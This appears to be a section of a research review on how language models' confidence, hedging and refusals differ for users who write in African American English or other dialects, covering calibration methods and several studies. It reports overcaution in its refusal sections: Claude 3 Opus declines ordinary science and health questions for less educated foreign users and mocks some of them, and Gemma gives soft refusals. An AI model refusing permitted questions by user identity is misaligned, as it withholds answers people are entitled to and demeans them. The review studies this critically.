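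*MSQA* reports overconfidence on questions about local culture, but the wording of the questions probably has little to do with it. Translating them into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, so the main difficulty was the subject matter. An SAE speaker who asks about a local custom may therefore encounter the same overconfidence. Models also differed in how often they abstained. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 38.8% of the questions and got 21.7% wrong, while GPT-5.5 abstained on 1.7% and got 43.2% wrong.

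Confidence can also fall when accuracy does not. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, asked models to rate how hard a text was to read and to state, from 1 to 9, how sure they were that human raters would agree. They then used the ratings to tell encyclopedia articles for adults from versions rewritten for children. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings correctly separated 94.7% of the 150 French pairs and 88.7% of the 150 English pairs, but its average confidence was lower in French (7.57) than in English (8.03). The accuracy gap is only nine pairs and could be due to chance. The model also stated its confidence in each rating, not in the comparison between two articles. Still, the result is a reason to check for underconfidence in dialects too.

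### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct confidence is to make every answer less certain, or more certain, by the same rule. A model gives each option a score zⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number T first:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A temperature (T) above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, the 97% becomes 77% at T = 2 and 60% at T = 3. The top option stays on top, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer chooses the T that makes the correct answers in a labelled sample most probable.

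*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) applied the method to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, the latter adapted for Arabic. The questions came from medical exams, 2,816 in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Before correction, Qwen's confidence in English averaged 95%, but its accuracy was 56%. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 10.9.

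| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Errors among the 20% most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.58 | 54% |

After correction, Jais in Arabic has a lower ECE than Qwen in English, but its confidence scores are less useful. 98% of its Arabic answers fell into two bins, with average confidence of 27% and 33%, when guessing would give 24% accuracy. These low scores are accurate but almost useless, because nearly every answer gets a similar one. Qwen in English gave 12% of its answers a corrected confidence of about 83%, and 92% of those were right, so a user could act on those scores. Temperature scaling can lower inflated confidence, but it has almost no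 effect on how answers rank, so it can't fix scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The Arabic and English exams differ in subject, level and number of options, so the table can't show that Arabic itself caused the weaker results. Comparing the two models on the same questions is safer, although their prompts differed.

A single temperature can also fail when groups need opposite corrections. Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature for all languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, and its average ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.154. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in the other languages, and its ECE rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.234.

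Khan and Misri saw a larger failure on clean text. Laya was 22 points overconfident on questions with 11 or more options and 5 points underconfident on those with three to five. Relative to Laya's existing settings, the questions with more options needed a temperature of 4.20 and those with fewer needed 0.75. A shared temperature of 2.43 raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while separate temperatures lowered it to 0.039. If a model were overconfident on AAE and well calibrated on SAE, a shared temperature would likewise correct its confidence on AAE too little and make its SAE answers look less reliable than they are.

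Even the separate groups were too broad. On questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese texts and overconfident by 15 on Arabic ones. When the pair held out a test set covering 12 languages, fitted the temperatures on the other data, and applied them to the held-out set, its ECE rose from 0.058 to 0.092. A single temperature for "dialect" could similarly be wrong for both Singaporean English and AAE.

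Measuring confidence at a model's earlier layers may help where rescaling can't. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output sets the token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same final step to each earlier layer and recorded the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In nearly all the other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, perhaps because training centred on English reshapes the final layers. For each language, they then averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last. LLaMA3's ECE fell from 0.224 to 0.060, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, which temperature scaling could not have achieved. Aya's AUROC did not improve. The method needs access to the model's internals and a small labelled sample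 in each language.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence figure with a set of possible answers. A medical chatbot might answer "B or C" when it can't rule out either. The developer decides how often the set must contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and uses labelled questions to find how large the sets must be.

For each labelled question, the developer subtracts the model's probability for the correct option from 1. With 99 labelled questions, the 90th smallest result becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the options have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

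The method works with any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the labelled questions and the new ones come from the same mix. In Mariya's tests, the share of sets containing the right answer was always within 0.6 points of the target, but poor models produced large sets. At the 90% target, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, and Jais's Arabic sets contained 89%. Two-thirds of those Jais sets listed every option, so they gave the user no information.

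The guarantee applies to the average question, not to each group of users. Coverage of 90% overall can hide a gap between groups, just as a pooled calibration error of zero can. For example, if the sets contain the right answer for 92% of 900 SAE questions but only 72% of 100 dialect questions, overall coverage is still 90%. Mariya found similar gaps between medical subjects. With a 90% target, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 78% of Arabic surgery questions and 81% of English microbiology questions.

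If the developer sets the threshold on SAE questions alone, the guarantee doesn't apply to dialect questions. Laya and Jev failed to meet their 95% guarantee on text with typos for the same reason. Setting a separate threshold on labelled dialect questions would restore the guarantee, but dialect speakers might then receive longer lists of possible answers.

### Passing uncertain questions to a larger model

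Companies can also use confidence to save money. A small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a larger, more expensive one only if the small model's confidence is low.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Even the larger versions had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the top two options and passed on the half of the questions with the smallest gaps.

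On reading comprehension and topic classification, passing the least confident half of the questions to a larger model raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points more than passing on a random half. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, it brought no significant gain for two of the three model families. Low confidence on that test was barely better than chance at identifying the errors the larger model could correct, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The small models got 63% to 86% of their most confident fifth of answers wrong.

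On average, English speakers were the most clearly disadvantaged. The system passed 44% of English questions on for help, compared with 51% in Hindi, 52% in Urdu and 53% in Bangla, because the small models were generally more confident in English. Passing on an equal share from each language would have raised average English accuracy from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered accuracy in the other three by 0.3 to 0.6 points. English had the highest accuracy either way. Across the nine combinations of task and model family, English received the least help in five, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. In one combination, the gap between the most and least helped languages reached 30 points.

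Dialect speakers could therefore gain or lose from such a system. If the small model is underconfident on their questions, the system will send more of them to the larger model than necessary. If the small model misreads a question and stays confident, as GPT-4o mini may have done with the ethanol question, the system will keep the wrong answer. Equal shares reduced overall accuracy only slightly in this study, but the system must be able to identify which group each question belongs to. Equal shares also don't guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups need more help than others.

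### What recalibrating for a dialect would take

To correct a model's confidence for AAE, a developer would first need AAE questions with known answers. Khan and Misri found that ten labelled examples per group were nearly enough to fit a temperature, while methods with more adjustable parameters needed 20 to 80. ReDial's 1,216 questions, which already have answers, would be ample by that standard. Checking the correction takes far more data than fitting it. Roelofs and colleagues needed thousands of answers to detect small calibration errors.

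The examples used to fit a correction must also resemble what users will write. Khan and Misri's corrections improved 31 of 33 versions of Laya when they fitted and tested them on random parts of the same collection, but only 21 when they tested them on a whole set of texts left out of the fitting. A correction fitted on questions that people carefully rewrote in AAE might not suit short messages from a phone.

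Unlabelled questions are easier to collect and may be enough for a rough correction. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had a model answer each question twice and recorded whether the answers agreed. They fitted a rule that turns the model's original confidence into the expected rate of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. Applied to token probabilities, the rule cut average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 across 36 combinations of models and question sets, but did not improve separation. When the rule was fitted on maths problems in one group of languages and tested on problems in another group, ECE was 0.081, compared with 0.135 for the uncorrected probabilities.

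Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule carries over any mistake the model makes consistently. If a model misreads the ethanol question the same way every time, the rule will count the repeated error as a sign of reliability. A small labelled sample of dialect questions would show whether this is happening.

The system also needs a way to detect when to apply the correction. Classifying a user as an AAE speaker in effect means guessing their race, and a company that stores the guess has built a racial profile. The guess may also be unreliable, since even the best models that Oh and colleagues tested often misidentified the dialect of a whole conversation, and a single short question provides much less evidence.

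A system could check only the question for features such as existential "it", adjust its confidence and then discard what it detected, without classifying the person. Such checks would still affect some groups more than others, and a developer would have to confirm that they don't lower confidence too much on correct answers. Users could also choose a dialect in the settings, though many wouldn't know that the option existed or why it mattered.

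Correction may not always need both separate cut-offs and separate temperatures. A single cut-off on Laya's original confidence accepted only 7% of answers when errors were held near 10%. Using one cut-off for each group of questions accepted 45%, about as many as a single cut-off after recalibration. A developer who can recognize the affected questions could therefore leave the confidence figures unchanged and send more of those questions for checking, as long as users never see the figures.

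Zhou and colleagues trained a simple selector that chooses which layer's confidence to use without identifying the language. Its only input is how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer. On maths problems, it halved LLaMA3's average ECE outside English, from 0.384 to 0.192, about as much as the method that requires knowing the language. On factual questions, the improvement was small, from 0.257 to 0.237. The selector made calibration worse in English, where ECE rose from 0.148 to 0.201 on the maths problems and from 0.155 to 0.220 on the factual questions. Nobody appears to have tried it on dialects, where the differences between layers may be smaller.

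## Hedging words and repeated answers when questions are in dialect

Chat users can gauge a model's confidence themselves by looking for hedging words and by repeating a question to see whether the answers agree. Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared model layers) measured both signals in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (March 2025). On AAE questions, the models made more mistakes, gave less consistent answers and used more tentative words in their explanations. But the researchers didn't test whether these signs of doubt were more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

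### Rewriting exam questions in AAE

Zhou and colleagues took 2,850 questions from MMLU, 50 from each subject, and 1,333 from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They had a language model rewrite the questions in AAE using 11 rules. The rules covered features such as habitual "be" and existential "it", but not respellings such as "dat" for "that".

Twelve native speakers of AAE compared the method with an earlier converter on 100 sentences and preferred the new versions 74% to 79% of the time for fluency, coherence, clarity and overall quality. Three others rated the new versions 7.97 out of 10 for realism, against 7.62 for the old ones. But GPT-4 wrote these sentences for the evaluation, including one about exercise and diet, so the ratings don't measure how natural the exam questions sounded.

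To check whether the exam questions had kept their meaning in AAE, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo translate 100 of them back into SAE. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo then compared the results with the originals and judged 93.7% to mean the same. In one failure, a computing question asked which statement about a remote procedure call "is true". This phrase became "hold weight" in AAE and "is significant" in the translation back. The AAE version also changed "a different language" to "a foreign language" in an answer option about procedures written in another programming language.

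If 6.3% of the questions lost their meaning and GPT-4 could only guess at them, its MMLU accuracy would fall by about 3.6 points. That is a third of the 10.7 points it lost overall.

### Accuracy by subject

All seven models did worse in AAE in every subject area. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy and the average loss across the seven:

| Subject area | GPT-4, SAE | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4's loss | Average loss |
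|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Logic (Big-Bench Hard) | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |

These losses are much larger than the 1.8 points that GPT-4o mini lost on MMLU when Pan and colleagues used grammar rules to put the questions into AAE. The two studies used different models and also rewrote the questions differently. Pan and colleagues left the answer options alone, while Zhou and colleagues' converter rewrote them and also changed vocabulary. AAE speakers use words that no grammar rule covers, so the larger losses may be more realistic in that respect, but they also include results from the questions whose meaning changed.

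### How widely ten answers spread

For their consistency test, Zhou and colleagues compared ten answers to each of 100 MMLU questions or, according to their appendix, 63 questions from both benchmarks. They measured the spread of the ten answers by their entropy. If a share pᵢ of the answers choose option i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model answers B seven times and C three times. The entropy is −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3, which is 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88. Other splits give these values:

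| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 B | 0 |
| 9 B, 1 C | 0.47 |
| 7 B, 3 C | 0.88 |
| 7 B, 2 C, 1 D | 1.16 |
| 3 A, 3 B, 2 C, 2 D | 1.97 |

*CaliDist* (2026) converts entropy to a confidence percentage by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of different answers and subtracting the result from 1. This conversion gives seven Bs and three Cs a confidence of only 12%, although 70% of the answers are B.

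Entropy was higher in AAE for every model, and accuracy was lower:

| Model | Entropy, SAE | Entropy, AAE | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
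| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Someone who asked an AAE question several times would therefore have been more likely to notice a problem. But the seven results are not independent, because every model got the same rewritten questions, and a badly rewritten question could have made all seven models' answers less consistent.

### Did agreement fall far enough?

A developer could use the share of answers that match the most common one as the model's confidence. Zhou and colleagues don't report this share, but their average entropies put an upper limit on it. If they used base-2 logarithms, one answer in ten that differs from the most common one gives an entropy of 0.47, and each additional differing answer adds slightly less. GPT-4's average entropy of 0.90 in AAE would then require an average of at least 1.9 differing answers per question, so the most common answer had an average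 share of at most 81%. Since 76% of the answers were right, this confidence would have been at most five points too high. For Mistral, the same calculation shows it could have been up to 27 points too high.

GPT-4's SAE figures make this reassuring result doubtful. An entropy of 0.54 means that at least 11.5% of its answers differed from its most common answer to the same question, but only 12% of its answers were wrong. Both figures can be right only if GPT-4 hardly ever repeated the same wrong answer, which would be unusual. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet on trivia questions. In three further attempts at each question, DeepSeek repeated its mistake every time in four cases and Sonnet in two. One of GPT-4's two figures may therefore be wrong, and the fact that all seven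 models' results point in the same direction is safer evidence than the numbers for any one of them.

Even if agreement fell by the right amount on average, it may have fallen equally on right and wrong answers. To find out, a researcher would have to compare entropy on the AAE questions a model got right with entropy on those it got wrong. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports such a comparison for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU questions in several languages. Entropy averaged 0.41 on the questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong, so high entropy was a useful warning of error there. Zhou and colleagues collected ten answers per question, which would be enough to run the same check on AAE.

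### Entropy in newer models

All seven of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones lose less accuracy in AAE. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested more recent models on a revised version of ReDial, the benchmark that AAE speakers rewrote. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, so it gave about a third more wrong answers in AAE.

Yang also measured entropy in nine small open models, but over the possible next tokens at each point in a text rather than over repeated answers. Asking questions in AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points. It raised entropy in the question by 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) but changed entropy in the generated text by less than 0.03 nats. The models were less able to predict the wording of an AAE question, but their uncertainty when writing replies was almost unchanged.

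This finding is consistent with the earlier result. Most words in an explanation are easy to predict whichever answer it supports, so an average over all of them could hide a large change in entropy at the word that gives the answer. The finding suggests that a developer who monitors average token entropy could miss the extra mistakes in AAE.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated judgments varied more for AAE. Three models rated each tweet five times for traits such as intelligence. DeepSeek-V3's consistency on intelligence was 0.71 for SAE tweets and 0.56 for AAE tweets, and the other two models were also less consistent on AAE tweets. These ratings have no correct answer, so they can't show whether inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong.

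### Certainty words and simpler explanations

Zhou and colleagues told the models to explain every answer in SAE, whichever dialect the question was in. They then counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories using fixed lists. Explanations for SAE questions contained more words expressing certainty and fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Explanations for AAE questions contained more pronouns, social words and words for positive emotions.

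Explanations were also easier to read when the questions were in AAE. The Flesch score, which rises as sentences and words get shorter, was 40.5 for GPT-4's explanations for SAE questions and 48.5 for AAE ones. Across models, the increase ranged from 4.6 points for Mistral to 11.2 for Gemma 2. Scores below 50 usually indicate college-level text, and several models' explanations moved from that level to about the last year of high school. The explanations were about equally long for both dialects.

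Counting tentative words is a crude way to measure a model's doubt, because "perhaps" counts as tentative whether the model is unsure of its answer or is describing a dispute among historians. The chatbot's design also affects the count. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a GPT model's share of tentative words was 40% lower when it could search the web than when it couldn't.

Some of the word counts may also contain an error. Zhou and colleagues found wider gaps between the dialects in explanations written after the answer than in those written before it. But for explanations written before the answer, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have identical gaps on all six measures, and GPT-4's readability gap is 5.0 points instead of the 8.0 reported elsewhere.

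### More hedges, but on which answers?

An experiment that didn't involve dialect shows how hedging can increase without becoming more useful. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a key detail. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The share of wrong answers among those they gave rose from 39% for the full questions to 52% for the incomplete ones.

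| | Full question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| All answers with a hedge | about 14% | about 22% |

Hedging rose along with mistakes, as it did in AAE. But it doubled on right answers, while the small rise on wrong answers could be due to chance. Across both versions, three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and AUROC was only 0.56. A missing detail and an unfamiliar dialect can both make the user's meaning unclear to a model, but they are different problems. If dialect has the same effect, AAE speakers would see more hedges but be no better at spotting mistakes.

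Models can hedge more usefully when instructed to. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings of hedging phrases to turn hedges into confidence scores. Telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67 on PopQA and from 0.54 to 0.60 on another set of factual questions. Nobody appears to have tried this with questions in dialect.

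### Doubt or a change of tone

The tentative words may come from the model's style rather than from doubt. It might reply to an AAE question in a friendlier, less formal way, and "perhaps" might be part of that. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how people also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status.

Models adapt their style to the conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue existing conversations. The replies generally matched the preceding turn in features such as length and pronoun use more closely than randomly chosen replies did, although models trained to follow instructions adapted less. The user's mood may also matter, since *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who sounded anxious.

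Stereotypes could also lead a model to simplify its explanations to people who write in AAE. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated the writers of AAE texts as less educated.

Simple mirroring is a less likely cause because the models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* used little AAE in their replies. But a model can become more tentative or informal without writing any AAE.

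In Zhou and colleagues' results, a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training gave simpler explanations for AAE questions, with a Flesch score of 63.6 instead of 57.3, but was almost exactly as accurate. A simple explanation is therefore no sign that the model is unsure. Tone is a poor explanation for the rise in answer entropy, however, because there is no obvious reason a friendlier style would make a model answer B one time and C the next.

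An experiment could separate tone from doubt by independently varying the dialect of the question and the dialect of an unrelated opening remark. One user might chat about the weather in AAE and then ask an exam question in SAE, while another does the reverse. If tone causes the hedging, it should follow the dialect of the opening remark, even on questions the model always gets right. If doubt causes it, hedging should follow the dialect of the question and increase mainly where repeated answers disagree.

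The existing explanations would allow a quicker check. GPT-4 lost 14.2 points in social science and only 1.8 in logic, so if the hedges express doubt, they should have increased much more in social science. A similar increase in both would suggest a change of tone. In that case, "perhaps" would mean less in a reply to an AAE speaker, because it would also appear when there was no reason for doubt.

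### Prompts that narrow the gap

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by adding instructions to the prompt. These are GPT-4's results on MMLU:

| Added instruction | SAE | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 points |
| Be clear and accessible across dialects | 82.3% | 72.4% | 9.9 points |
| Act as an experienced teacher of diverse students | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 points |
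| Consider the question's linguistic and cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 points |
| Expect dialects and treat them as equally valid | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 points |
| All of these combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 points |

The combined prompt cut the accuracy gap by more than half, from 6.8 points to 2.9 for GPT-3.5, without lowering accuracy in SAE. GPT-4 still gave 29% more wrong answers in AAE than in SAE. The instruction to be clear mostly changed style, reducing the readability gap from 8.0 points to 2.7 but the accuracy gap by less than a point.

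The researchers don't report answer entropy for these prompts. GPT-4 got seven points more accurate in AAE, so its answers should also have become more consistent. If they varied as much as before, a confidence score based on agreement between repeated answers would have become too low.

Later work on prompts has mostly measured stereotypes instead of accuracy or hedging. When Kondapally and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B not to let dialect influence its ratings, the changes were small and mixed. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* that step-by-step reasoning reduced stereotyping in Claude Haiku. Having models criticize and revise a draft reduced stereotyping in every model they tested.

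Developers with access to a model's internals can also use the method in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which adjusts the model's internal state while it runs. Without it, six open models tended to continue AAE text in SAE. The adjustment shifted them towards the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting. A model that continues AAE text more faithfully may also understand AAE questions better, but the paper doesn't test this, or whether the model's hedges become more reliable.

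## How refusals vary with a user's wording and stated background

A refusal is the plainest confidence signal a chat user sees, but it helps only if the model refuses the right questions. A refusal is accurate if the model's answer would have been wrong or the request was harmful. A model with perfect refusal accuracy refuses in all of those cases and no others.

Most studies report only how often a model refuses, and nearly all of them vary either what users say about themselves or how they write, but not both. A result about one is weak evidence about the other, as with the four versions of the jacket question.

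### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Suppose SAE users and dialect users each ask a model 100 harmless questions. If the model answered everything, it would get 82 right for the SAE users and 62 for the dialect users. Instead, it declines ten questions from each group:

| | The model would be right | The model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It answers | SAE 80, dialect 56 | SAE 10, dialect 34 |
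| It declines | SAE 2, dialect 6 | SAE 8, dialect 4 |

The model refused 10 of 100 questions from each group. Eight of the refusals to SAE users prevented a mistake, but only four of those to dialect users did, about as many as if the model had refused questions at random. Of the answers it gave, 89% were right for SAE users and 62% for dialect users.

*MKA* (2025) describes a way for models to decide when to abstain and scores them on the same four outcomes. One score is the share of refusals that prevented a mistake, and another is the share of answers that were right. A model could get a perfect score on the second by answering one easy question and declining the other 99, so the method also counts how many questions the model answers. Harmful requests need a separate table because a factually correct answer to one is still a failure.

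The bottom row is the hardest to fill in because a refusal doesn't show what the model would have answered. A researcher can require the model to answer, or check whether it answers the same question correctly when a different user asks it.

### Biographies in front of standard-English questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) used the second approach in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short user biography before each of 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One biography describes Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD. Another describes Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third describes Alexei, from a Russian village, who speaks English "but not fancy, yes?"

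The researchers told the models to reply with one of the answer options, and counted any reply that chose none of them as a refusal. These are the refusal rates, averaged over both sets of questions:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
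| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused any group of users more often than it refused users who gave no biography, and the increase was large only for foreign users with little education. Neither little education nor a foreign background raised its refusal rate on its own.

Many of Claude's extra refusals were unwarranted. It refused to tell a less educated Iranian user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for all the other users and when given no biography. It also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, drugs and the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia.

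Some refusals looked like honest abstentions. In one, Claude wrote that it could not give a confident answer because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". That reason is about what the user was likely to know, so it doesn't indicate whether Claude's answer would have been right, even though a reader would take it as a warning that Claude didn't know.

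The researchers read through the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other two models. When asked about an egg shared by a group of animals, Claude imitated a rural American voice and complained about "mighty big scientific words". The count of refusals may include some replies that answered the question. In one published example of condescension, the reply to Alexei is in imitation Russian English but correctly gives the answer as a bar graph.

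### What the biographies did to accuracy

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The biographies in that comparison differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also wrote pairs that differed in education but kept the hobbies identical and the language very similar. These are the scores on the science questions:

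| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was about 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than with no biography. Refusals count as incorrect, so the drop includes both refusals and wrong answers. At least a quarter of the questions were ones Claude answered correctly with no biography but not for this user. If Claude had refused only the questions it was likely to get wrong, it would have declined mainly the 4.4% that it failed with no biography.

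Llama's results fit the researchers' account less well. In this experiment it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. It scored 89% to 90% for more educated Americans with a different set of biographies, adapted from those of real PhD students, which is at least 22 points above the figure in the table. The text of a biography can therefore matter as much as the kind of person it describes. GPT-4's results also depended on the set of biographies. For less educated users, it lost two to three points on the science questions with one set and almost nothing with the other.

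None of the questions were in dialect, and only some of the biographies used non-standard English. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies written by a language model are caricatures. Jimmy's biography comes closest to dialect, with phrases such as "my talkin' ain't always proper", and Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than people who gave no biography. If anything, this suggests that non-standard American grammar outside the question did not make Claude more likely to refuse.

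The results also come from older models. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024 and GPT-4 from 2023, although MIT News' *Study* called all three state-of-the-art when the team presented the paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The experiment may have become more realistic, since chatbots with a memory can carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who once mentioned leaving school early could then have that biography attached to every later question.

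### Stated identity and dialect wording compared

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether models respond to what users say about themselves or to how they write. The researchers gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no background but wrote the instruction in African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The control was a plain instruction in Standard American English (SAE) with no background.

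Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusals came in two kinds. In a hard refusal, it declined outright, and in a soft refusal, it replied with something like "please provide the full prompt" instead of doing the task. The table covers 2,201 prompts in each condition:

| What Gemma saw | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Soft refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 7 | 28.6% |
| Stated White identity | 440 | 15 | 20.0% |
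| Stated Singaporean identity | 408 | 6 | 18.5% |
| AAE instruction | 116 | 3 | 5.3% |
| SAE instruction (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.3% |
| Singlish instruction | 16 | 2 | 0.7% |

Dialect wording brought far fewer refusals than a stated identity, as Haq and Saldías stress. But an AAE speaker who says nothing about their background should be compared with an SAE speaker who does the same. On that comparison, AAE wording did not lower refusals. The soft refusal rate was one percentage point higher than in the control, a difference of 21 replies that may be due to chance. Only Singlish brought clearly fewer refusals than plain SAE.

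Race also explains less of the gap than the top row suggests. Stating a White identity raised soft refusals by almost 16 points over the control, and stating a Black identity raised them by nearly nine points more, so about two-thirds of the increase for Black users also occurred for White users. One reason may be that the profile went into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message, and the control had no profile there. The nine-point gap between Black and White users is better evidence of unequal treatment, because those two prompts differed by a single word.

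Some soft refusals ask the user for the full prompt, which can be a reasonable reply. One prompt was "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and a person who received it might well ask for the rest of the sentence. The researchers count such replies as refusals because the user asked for one sentence and didn't get it, and because Gemma completed 706 of the prompts in some conditions but not in others. The count is a fair measure of whether users got what they asked for. It gives little evidence about confidence, since asking for the full prompt doesn't suggest low confidence in an answer, and almost no evidence about caution, since none of the prompts was a harmful request and only 38 of 13,206 replies were hard refusals.

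The dialect wording was also very limited. Only the instruction was in AAE or Singlish, while the unfinished sentence stayed in SAE. Haq and Saldías wrote one AAE instruction with the help of a language model and used it for every prompt, so the 5.3% reflects a single sentence. As printed, that sentence includes "hit with a me a quick lil'", which has the wrong word order in both AAE and SAE. The researchers describe the instructions as cues that signal a dialect, not as natural speech.

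### When the text itself is in dialect

Two studies recorded refusals when the main text, and not only the instruction, was in dialect. In the first, Kondapally and colleagues had models rate AAE and SAE versions of the same tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the prompts with an AAE tweet, 39% of those with an SAE tweet, and 11% of those that showed both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model almost never refused.

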